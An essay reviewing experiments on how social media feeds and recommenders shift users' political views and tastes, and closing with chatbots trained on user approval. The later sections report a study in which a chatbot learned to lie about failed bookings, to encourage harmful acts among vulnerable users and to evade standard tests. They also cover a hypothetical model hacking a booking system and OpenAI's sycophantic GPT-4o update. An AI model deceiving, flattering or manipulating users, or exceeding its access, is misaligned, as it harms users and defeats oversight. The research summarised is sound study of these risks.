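In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a "For you" tab, which an algorithm fills, and a "Following" tab, which shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. This let researchers test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned tab always or most of the time.

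Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The experiment randomly assigned users of each feed to keep it or switch to the other, creating four groups.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

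These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the question about Trump, for example, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the effect could be negligible or fairly large. The experiment also measured many outcomes, which increases the risk that some will look significant by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which shifted 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

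Switching the algorithm off did nothing comparable. These are the averages for the four groups, in percent:

| Outcome | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched on | Started on algorithm, stayed | Started on algorithm, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
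| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

If seven weeks without the algorithm had undone its effect, the index of attitudes should have fallen by about 0.12 in the last group compared with the third. Instead it rose by 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. A weak test doesn't explain this result. The estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise than the one for switching it on, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithm and only about 1,200 on the chronological feed.

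Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people said they supported. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. People can become more worried about crime over a summer without becoming Republicans. This might also help explain the Meta results, since those experiments relied heavily on broad measures of polarization. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* similarly says that survey questions about general attitudes often show no effect even when a feed has changed a great deal.

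X also appears to carry more political content than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with 13.5% of the Facebook feeds in the Meta study. The two teams classified posts differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An algorithm has more opportunity to affect people's politics if half of what it ranks is political.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

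Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the result. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a slightly larger share of conservative posts (17.1% instead of 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27.3% instead of 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% instead of 26.7%). Its posts had received nearly five times as many likes on average.

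People who switched to the algorithm saw conservative activists there and began to follow some of them. Following an account puts its posts in the chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. If they had then turned the algorithm off, they would still have seen posts from accounts they had found through it. Longer-standing users of the algorithm had presumably followed such accounts in the same way before the experiment began, and switching it off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

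This is plausible, and it would explain why the Meta experiments found nothing. But switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 points. That alone could hardly produce all of a 5-point or 7-point change in attitudes, although people who already followed such accounts may have added more of them. Some of the effect probably came directly from seeing different posts for seven weeks.

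Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm's effects last by comparing people who started on the chronological feed with people who started on the algorithmic one. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The study randomly assigned the feed people used during the experiment, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. Chronological users were older and more likely to be white, have a degree and use X for news. They had also changed a default setting. Perhaps such people respond more strongly to a new feed, and the algorithm would not have affected everyone else even when they first used it.

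To test this, the researchers reweighted each set of people to match the other's age, education and other characteristics, and the results held. They also used people's characteristics to predict who was likely to have started on the chronological feed, and found that the algorithm did not affect those people differently. They could not rule out a difference in something they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

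The table also shows that, after seven weeks on the algorithm, people who had switched to it gave answers close to those of its long-standing users. We would expect this if the algorithm had once shifted those users' views too and the effect had then levelled off. This is only a hint, because the two groups might have had different views to begin with.

If the effect does last, it could be because of the accounts people follow or because they have changed their minds. In the first case, a user could undo much of it in ten minutes by unfollowing those accounts, but in the second, unfollowing them would do little. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it can't show what happens after months or years.

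Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The algorithm showed both groups more conservative content, so the difference suggests that it moved people further in a direction they were already open to.

None of this shows that X's algorithm learned to make its users more predictable, as Russell claims feeds do. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention. On his account, the algorithm promotes whatever political content gets the most engagement, and on X in 2023 that content happened to be conservative. In another country or year, it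 might have been something else. To support Russell's claim, researchers would need to show that the shift in people's views made them more profitable to serve. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among those who switched the algorithm on, but more engaging posts would have caused that even if nobody's views had changed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

The X experiment tested a company's existing algorithm, but researchers can also build their own ranking to find out what a feed could do. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some participants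 and up for others, and control groups kept the usual order.

The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. People who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them felt about 2 points colder. So affective polarization can change within days, even though it did not change in the three-month Meta experiments or the seven-week experiment on X.

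The results most likely differ because Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they thought were causing harm. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In the Meta study, for instance, it reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content. Targeting the wrong thing may not help either. Piccardi and colleagues note that earlier field experiments tried to reduce polarization by altering feeds, for example by showing people more content from the other party, and produced both decreases and increases.

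Worryingly, if ten days of reordering a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, a system under pressure to change users in this way would have a way to do it. But the effect was small, and Piccardi and colleagues chose its direction. They didn't test whether maximizing engagement would lead a feed to cause such a change.

### Experiments with YouTube's recommendations

YouTube is a common example in stories about radicalization, in which each video leads to a slightly more extreme one. To test this, researchers have to separate what the recommender suggests from what the viewer would have looked for anyway. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), using bots that first watched the same videos as a real person. One bot then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed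 YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the bots that copied real people. The difference was greatest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. If a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos. Gauthier and colleagues count this study among several of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only content that matches their views.

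This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender did not pull the typical viewer towards extremes, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. It is much weaker evidence about whether recommendations change people, because a bot has no tastes to alter. A real viewer might come to enjoy partisan videos because of early recommendations and then search for more on his own, and this method would count those searches as what he wanted all along.

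Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change people's political views in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave nearly 9,000 participants across four experiments either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little consistent effect on their opinions about the policies in the videos.

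Because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted, their experiment comes closer than the Meta experiments to testing the effect of introducing an influence. But participants spent only a short time on the site, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experiments of this size can't reliably detect very small effects. Their results make it unlikely that a single session of slanted videos changes many minds. The results don't cover someone who has watched such videos every night for two years, and nobody could ethically assign people to do that.

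### Whether users became easier to satisfy

Together, these experiments suggest that some feeds cause small shifts in some political attitudes, and that the size and direction of the shifts depend on the platform and the timing. The X experiment gives some reason to think that part of the shift can remain after the algorithm that caused it is switched off. But the argument about lock-in requires a change that brings people's wants closer to what the feed supplies, so that they have less to complain about. A user who becomes more worried about crime is not obviously happier with X, and she might like it less if it now upsets her.

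The surveys did not really address this. Gauthier and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, and neither switch made a significant difference. Participants who switched to the algorithm were less likely to cut down their use of X, but as with the woman and her furniture clips, we can't tell from continued use whether someone is getting what she came for. A better test would combine two existing methods. Researchers could switch the algorithm on for a random group and, some months later, give everyone the same mixture of posts to rate, as Milli and colleagues did in their audit of Twitter. If the people with the algorithm had come to prefer the kind of posts it selects, they would rate those posts higher than the control group did. The researchers could also ask both groups what they would change about their feeds.

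A side result from Nyhan and colleagues is the nearest thing to a test of whether people's tastes adapt quickly to what they are shown, and it suggests that they don't. After weeks of seeing fewer like-minded posts, participants were more likely than the control group to engage with each like-minded post they saw, and slightly less likely to engage with each post from the other side. If tastes adapted quickly, both differences should have been in the opposite direction.

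The ranking could explain part of this. If Facebook pushes most like-minded posts down a feed, the few that remain near the top may be the ones the participant was always most likely to click on, while the posts that replace the demoted ones may be ones that would normally rank too low to appear. Still, these numbers show little or no sign that people had learnt to want what they were getting.

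## What is known about changes in taste and habit

Most of what people want from a feed, such as songs, films, jokes and occasional practical help, has nothing to do with politics. Companies record these choices in great detail. It is still hard to tell from the records whether feeds change people's tastes because, as already mentioned, what people choose depends partly on what they are offered.

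Suppose the woman's feed shows her 50 tutorials and 50 clips in a week, and she watches 40% of each. A year later it shows her 20 tutorials and 80 clips, and she still watches 40% of each. Clips have grown from 50% to 80% of her viewing, although nothing in these numbers suggests that her taste has changed. For each kind of video,

videos watched = videos shown × conversion rate,

where the conversion rate is the share of the videos on offer that she watches. A new menu changes the first factor, and a new taste should change the second.

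Even the conversion rate is an imperfect measure of taste. If the system gets better at choosing clips, she will watch a larger share of them even if she likes clips in general no more than before. The logs also contain very little about the videos she never saw. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), point out that a missing click may only mean the user didn't know about an item. Recommenders make this worse because they mostly show people things they are already likely to rate highly.

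Researchers need more than clicks to detect a change in taste. They can ask people what they like, look at what people seek out where the recommender has no control, or give two groups different options for a period, then offer both the same options and compare their choices.

### Ratings that influence ratings

Asking people what they want works only if the system hasn't influenced their answers. Many sites show a predicted rating beside each item, such as four stars out of five. In experiments published in 2013, Adomavicius and co-authors randomly raised or lowered these predictions and then asked people for their own ratings.

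Adomavicius and colleagues found that when they raised or lowered the rating displayed to people, those people's own ratings moved in the same direction, by about 0.35 stars for each star of change. This happened with films, television shows, songs and jokes. It happened even when people had just finished watching something, so the effect can't be explained simply by people forgetting how much they enjoyed it and relying on the displayed rating. In another experiment, participants listened to song samples and then said how much they would pay for the songs. An extra star in the displayed rating raised that price by almost 20%.

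It isn't clear whether people who saw higher predicted ratings enjoyed the songs more. A high prediction might lead someone to listen for a song's good points, or she might enjoy the song just as much either way and use the prediction to decide what rating to give it. The second explanation is more consistent with another result, in which a list of recommended items without ratings had no discernible effect on people's later ratings. If a recommendation by itself changed what people liked, the list should have had some effect too. Most video feeds don't display predicted ratings, so this effect probably doesn't apply to them.

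Where sites do display ratings, the effect can hide mistakes. Suppose a system predicts five stars for a show that a viewer would otherwise have given three. If the 0.35 figure holds across two stars, she will give it 3.7, and the system will record an error of 1.3 stars instead of 2. About a third of the error is then missing from the data the company would use to correct it. Adomavicius and colleagues write that little research has looked at whether this influence lasts for even a day or a month.

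### Films and podcasts

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, used it to find out why people watch what a site recommends. For each user, they took the 750 unwatched films that the site predicted the user would like most, and randomly divided them into three sets of 250. The site could recommend films from the first set. It never recommended films from the second set, but it asked the user in surveys how much she expected to like some of them, which made her aware of those films without endorsing them. The site neither recommended nor asked about films in the third set.

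The study followed 1,006 users for about six months. They watched about 3.0% of the films in the first set, 1.4% in the second, and 1.2% in the third. Reminding people that a film exists therefore explains only a small part of a recommendation's effect.

Much of the rest of the effect seems to come from the information that recommendations give users. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It also raised the chance that they would open the film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. Users were more likely to watch the films they expected to like. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way of collecting these expectations that would let other researchers study them.

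Aridor and colleagues assumed that each user had a fixed taste and was gradually learning which films suited it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether recommendations change taste, but it does show how similar learning and a change of taste can look. Someone who tries a Korean thriller because the site recommended it might enjoy it and watch ten more. Her viewing has changed, perhaps permanently, but she may always have had a taste for such films. The researchers found some evidence for this kind of learning, since watching one film seemed to make people surer about similar ones.

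The experiments on displayed ratings complicate this explanation. MovieLens shows users its predicted rating for each film, and their expectations may have moved towards that rating partly because they saw it, whether or not it was useful.

An experiment on Spotify came closer to testing what people look for on their own. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, 2020) studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen suggested ten podcasts to each subscriber. One group got suggestions based on the music they listened to, and the other got the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

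Personalized suggestions increased the number of podcasts played per user by 29%, but made each person's listening less varied on average. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is −Σ *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the share of a person's listening in each category. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, an equal split between comedy and news scores 0.69, and an 80–20 split scores 0.50. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. A measure of how much listening differed between people rose by 6%.

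The suggestions appeared only on the home screen, but they also affected what people played from the rest of the app, such as the search page and their own libraries. There, the personalized group played 10% more podcasts per user, and the variety of each listener's podcasts was about 3% lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations might affect people's preferences. A simpler possible explanation is that people found a podcast on the home screen one day and opened it from their library the next, which would add to this effect without any change in taste.

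The researchers followed these users for eleven weeks after the experiment. The effects shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, both on the home screen and elsewhere. The number of podcasts on the home screen varied a lot during those weeks, which makes the follow-up harder to interpret. Still, if two weeks of suggestions had given people lasting new tastes, we would expect a larger difference between the two groups to have remained. Holtz and colleagues conclude that a company can "course correct" if its recommendations have undesirable effects.

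### Learning to ignore advertisements

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google has tested whether users learn to respond differently to the advertisements on its search pages. The researchers might show one group of users more advertisements than another for several weeks, then show both groups the same ones. If the first group then clicks less often than the second, the difference must come from something its members learned during the earlier period.

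The researchers found such differences. They call a learned fall in people's tendency to click on advertisements "ads blindness", and a learned rise "ads sightedness". Which of these developed depended on the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on, including the quality of the pages they linked to. Partly because of these findings, Google halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results.

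This is probably a change in belief or attention. A man who has clicked on six useless advertisements for shoes may still want shoes as much as ever but doubt that the seventh is worth a look. His response also makes it harder to lock in a bad outcome. Showing more advertisements can raise clicks in the short term, but if people learn to ignore them, clicks eventually fall and the company has a financial reason to improve, even if nobody complains. Optimizing a proxy such as clicks can therefore be self-correcting, provided that the company waits long enough to see the fall.

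The Google method would be harder to use on a personalized feed, because two groups given the same algorithm would still see different options if the algorithm had learned different things about them.

### Habits that outlast a break

A habit can keep someone using a product without making her any happier with it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for habits in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid a randomly chosen group to use Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers less for three weeks.

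While the payments lasted, this group used these apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. If use depended only on how much people liked the apps and what they were being paid, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended. The lasting reduction suggests that using the apps today makes people more likely to use them tomorrow.

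It also suggests that the effect of past use fades fairly quickly. The remaining reduction fell by about 37% between one three-week period and the next. If it kept falling at that rate, it would halve every four or five weeks and be less than a minute a day within six months. This is only a rough forecast because it is based on two measurements.

The economists also let some participants set daily time limits for themselves, without paying them to do so. Over 12 weeks, people with this option used the apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a reduction of about 16%. People who were using their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits that restricted them. Using a model of habit and self-control, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but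 the limits alone show that some people want to use these apps less than they do, so they can still object to their habit.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Several weeks after they were free to return, these users were spending about a fifth less time on Facebook's mobile app than the control group. The payment they wanted to give up Facebook for another four weeks had also fallen, by up to 14%.

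This fall in valuation is closer to a change in wants than anything in the studies of films or podcasts, since people were putting a price on how much they wanted Facebook. But the experiment can't show whether they wanted it less because the habit had weakened or because they had learned that a month without it was pleasant. Most of the valuation remained after the break. That doesn't mean Facebook had permanently changed them, because their friends were still on it, which would be a reason to want it whatever their habits.

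### A lasting change in the feed

Behaviour can also stay different after an experiment because the recommender system has changed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse an experiment from spring 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to bed. For about a week, it made these videos more likely to appear between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users. It boosted at most one such video per person, and a typical user gets about 400 videos a day.

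The reminders seem to have kept people up. The chosen users spent about 14% more time on the app at night than the control group during the campaign, and still spent 3.6% more eight weeks later. Their total time on the app rose by about 2% during the campaign, and this effect lasted around six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think that most of the change was in the recommender, although these figures alone might suggest that the campaign had created a habit. On their account, the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminders revealed this interest, and the system then adjusted their feeds. To test the idea, they separated what the feed showed people from the conversion rate, as in the equation above. After the campaign, the feed showed more videos from categories that were popular with fans of celebrity videos, such as games and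 anime. Conversion rates also rose in nearly every category, with no clear connection to celebrities. The researchers infer that the system had also become better at choosing individual videos.

I would treat this explanation with some caution because the share of games videos rose by 3.9% in relative terms over the following eight weeks, whereas the share of celebrity videos themselves rose by only 0.6%. The effect is also surprisingly large for a single video. Only 18% of the chosen users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so seeing one would have to have nearly doubled the time these people spent on the app at night. People who stay up later for any reason may also watch different things at 2 a.m., which would change their feeds too.

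Whatever the explanation, lasting behaviour is weak evidence of lasting tastes, as with the accounts people followed on X. Here the lasting change may be in the system's record of the user. An engineer could reset that record, whether or not she wanted to.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Because companies rarely let outsiders run long experiments, many studies of feedback between users and recommenders rely on simulations. Simulations can cover years of use, but they don't measure how real people's tastes respond. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers using data on Amazon purchases and found that recommendations made each shopper's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on fewer products.

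The team's next paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), qualified the first half of this result. Simulated users who followed recommendations more often did make more varied purchases than those who followed them less. But when the researchers held the rate of following recommendations constant, each user's purchases became less varied over time with every recommender they tested. Comparing groups can therefore give the opposite result from comparing the same users over time, even in the same simulation.

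The decline partly reflects how the simulated users choose. When they ignore the recommender, 40% of the items they consider come from their own past purchases and another 40% from whatever is popular with everyone. Past recommendations influence both lists, so they affect later choices even if nobody has come to like anything new, though a real person might get bored with the same items.

### Weeks of evidence and decades of change

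None of these experiments shows that a feed gave people a new taste that lasted. The studies of displayed ratings found changes in what people said they liked and what they would pay, but didn't establish that these changes lasted beyond the session. The MovieLens and Google results mostly concern information, and *Digital Addiction* is good evidence of habit. The Spotify result might have included a change in taste, but if so, most of it disappeared within weeks.

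The Spotify follow-up is also the longest of these after an intervention ended, but it lasted eleven weeks, about 1% of twenty years. Some experiments on feeds keep an intervention going for much longer. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment in which Facebook withheld advertisements from a randomly chosen group of users. Users who saw advertisements valued access to Facebook about as much as users who didn't. Advertisements may hardly bother people, they may be useful enough to make up for the annoyance, or people may have got used to them. Only the last would be a change in what people want, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. The experiment also didn't change how Facebook ranked other posts.

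As with affective polarization, short experiments could easily miss a slow change. A drift in tastes of one percentage point a year would add up to only 0.2 points in eleven weeks but 30 points in thirty years. There is no direct evidence for such a drift, but the experiments can't exclude it.

Some effects fade when an intervention stops, but this is only partly reassuring because most people don't stop using their feeds. A taste that depended on daily exposure could last as long as the exposure did. It would still be easier to undo than a permanent change, since a long holiday, a broken phone or a few months on a rival service might be enough to bring back the person's old taste and old complaints.

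The results may also depend on who took part. MovieLens admits only adults, and the experiment there recruited people who had already rated more than 100 films. The Spotify subscribers were new to podcasts, but they had listened to enough music for the company to predict what they would like. Settled tastes may be unusually hard to change. Children might be easier to influence, and a child who has used a feed since she was five may have no earlier taste to return to. Testing this would require comparing children who grew up with a feed to similar children who did not, which none of these experiments did.

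## Chatbots trained on what users approve of

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its developers then turn it into a chatbot with further training, much of which depends on what people like. Typically, paid raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a preference model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Under a standard formula, the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

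$e^{r_A} / (e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})$,

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, raters should pick it about 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common.

Companies can also train chatbots on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users can give each reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this feedback costs nothing to collect and helps a company tailor replies to each user.

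Either way, approval is a proxy for what helps the user. Suppose the woman from the furniture example sends a chatbot a photograph of her first repaired chair, and one of the joints is weak. A reply that explained the problem would help her more, but she would probably rather hear that the chair looks lovely. If praise gets more thumbs-up, training makes praise more common. After a few months she may use the chatbot mainly for the praise, and she will then rate it highly even though the joints she makes are still weak.

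A chatbot can also win approval without changing what anyone wants. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives an example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and puts her name on somebody else's reservation. She gives a thumbs-up because she sees that she has a table, but she would object if she knew how the model got it.

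As with feeds, the pressure to change users depends on how long a period the reward covers. It would be stronger if the company rewarded the chatbot for the woman's ratings over many months, or for how often she came back, than if it rewarded each reply separately.

### What a chatbot can do that a feed can't

A feed can only choose among existing videos, but a chatbot writes its replies, so it can produce something about this woman's chair, in a tone she likes, using whatever she has told it about her life. If she gets annoyed, a feed can show her a different video, while a chatbot can argue with her complaint and perhaps talk her out of it.

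People also tend to ask for advice when they haven't made up their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research on how people come to value an option more after choosing it, and reports that this happens most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. This suggests, but doesn't show, that people often consult chatbots when their preferences are easiest to change.

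A chatbot can learn which tricks work on which people more easily from users' ratings than from paid raters' choices. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this kind of training using other language models in place of users to give each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The researchers trained it on the feedback, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle.

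Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was behaving badly. When a booking failed because of a software error, it told users that the booking had succeeded. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users said they were tempted by drugs or violence, it encouraged them, because the simulated users in that setting approved of encouragement.

Most of this behavior exploits what users already want or can't see. Another setting came closer to changing what users want. Its simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks to get more users to go ahead. But the researchers had written the enjoyment into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

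It would also be unrealistic for every user to approve of encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2% of users approving. Those users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

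This kind of targeting is hard to catch. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it, because the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. They also improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to put people off travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to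 New York in such bad weather.

In that last result, the chatbot couldn't give users what they wanted, so it learned to make them want it less, which is the worry about lock-in on a small scale.

Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also picked up harmful behaviour. But all these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers rewarded results over as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get much worse. The experiments measured what a chatbot learns to do, not how many real people would reward it or how long any effect on them would last.

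### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

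A modest change in how much users' ratings count could do this. In a made-up example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.68 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI also tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. This is an example of the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, which here selected a flattering version. OpenAI's tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings, so they could also favour a version that people come back to more often.

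OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The episode is good evidence that approval can pull a chatbot away from what its developers intended. It is much weaker evidence of lock-in, because OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed it within days, before users had much time to change. Some users did protest, however, when OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether.

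Other training signals may be less prone to this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a preference model at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. They wrote 360 conversations in which a user invited an unhelpful kind of influence, for instance by asking Claude to make a moral judgement for them. They then generated 32 replies to each and checked which the preference model scored highest. Picking replies by score had little effect on how common this influence was, so the scores didn't favour it but didn't reliably penalise it either.

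### How long persuasion lasts

Researchers have more evidence about whether chatbots can change what people believe. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey straight afterwards leaned towards that side.

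Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed people for longer in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants told a chatbot why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the chatbot argued against their reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that only roughly two fifths of a conversation's effect on political attitudes remained after a month.

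Researchers had instructed these chatbots to persuade, so the experiments don't show that training on approval leads to persuasion. The experiments also measured beliefs and opinions about policy. A good argument can permanently change someone's mind about whether the moon landings happened, but it is less clear that one could permanently change whether she prefers praise to advice. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbot corrected people's mistakes, so the same ability can also help people notice when something has misled them.

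### A single conversation with an agreeable chatbot

A sycophantic chatbot reinforces what the user already thinks, which is easier than persuading them of something new. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

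The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, and rated their chances of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair, which suggests that many of them hadn't noticed the sycophancy.

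The experiment measured people's beliefs about who was right, their trust and their intentions immediately after one conversation. It compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one that disapproved, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gap. A chatbot that tells people they behaved badly might make them more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that this matters. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes aren't quite the same as those Cheng and colleagues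 measured. Cheng and colleagues had also left out a neutral version because people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement, which could also explain why the two chatbots in the 2026 study had similar effects.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments to last for weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters, such as relationships and everyday habits, every other day for three weeks.

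People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. In the sycophantic group, this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group, and by the end participants were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

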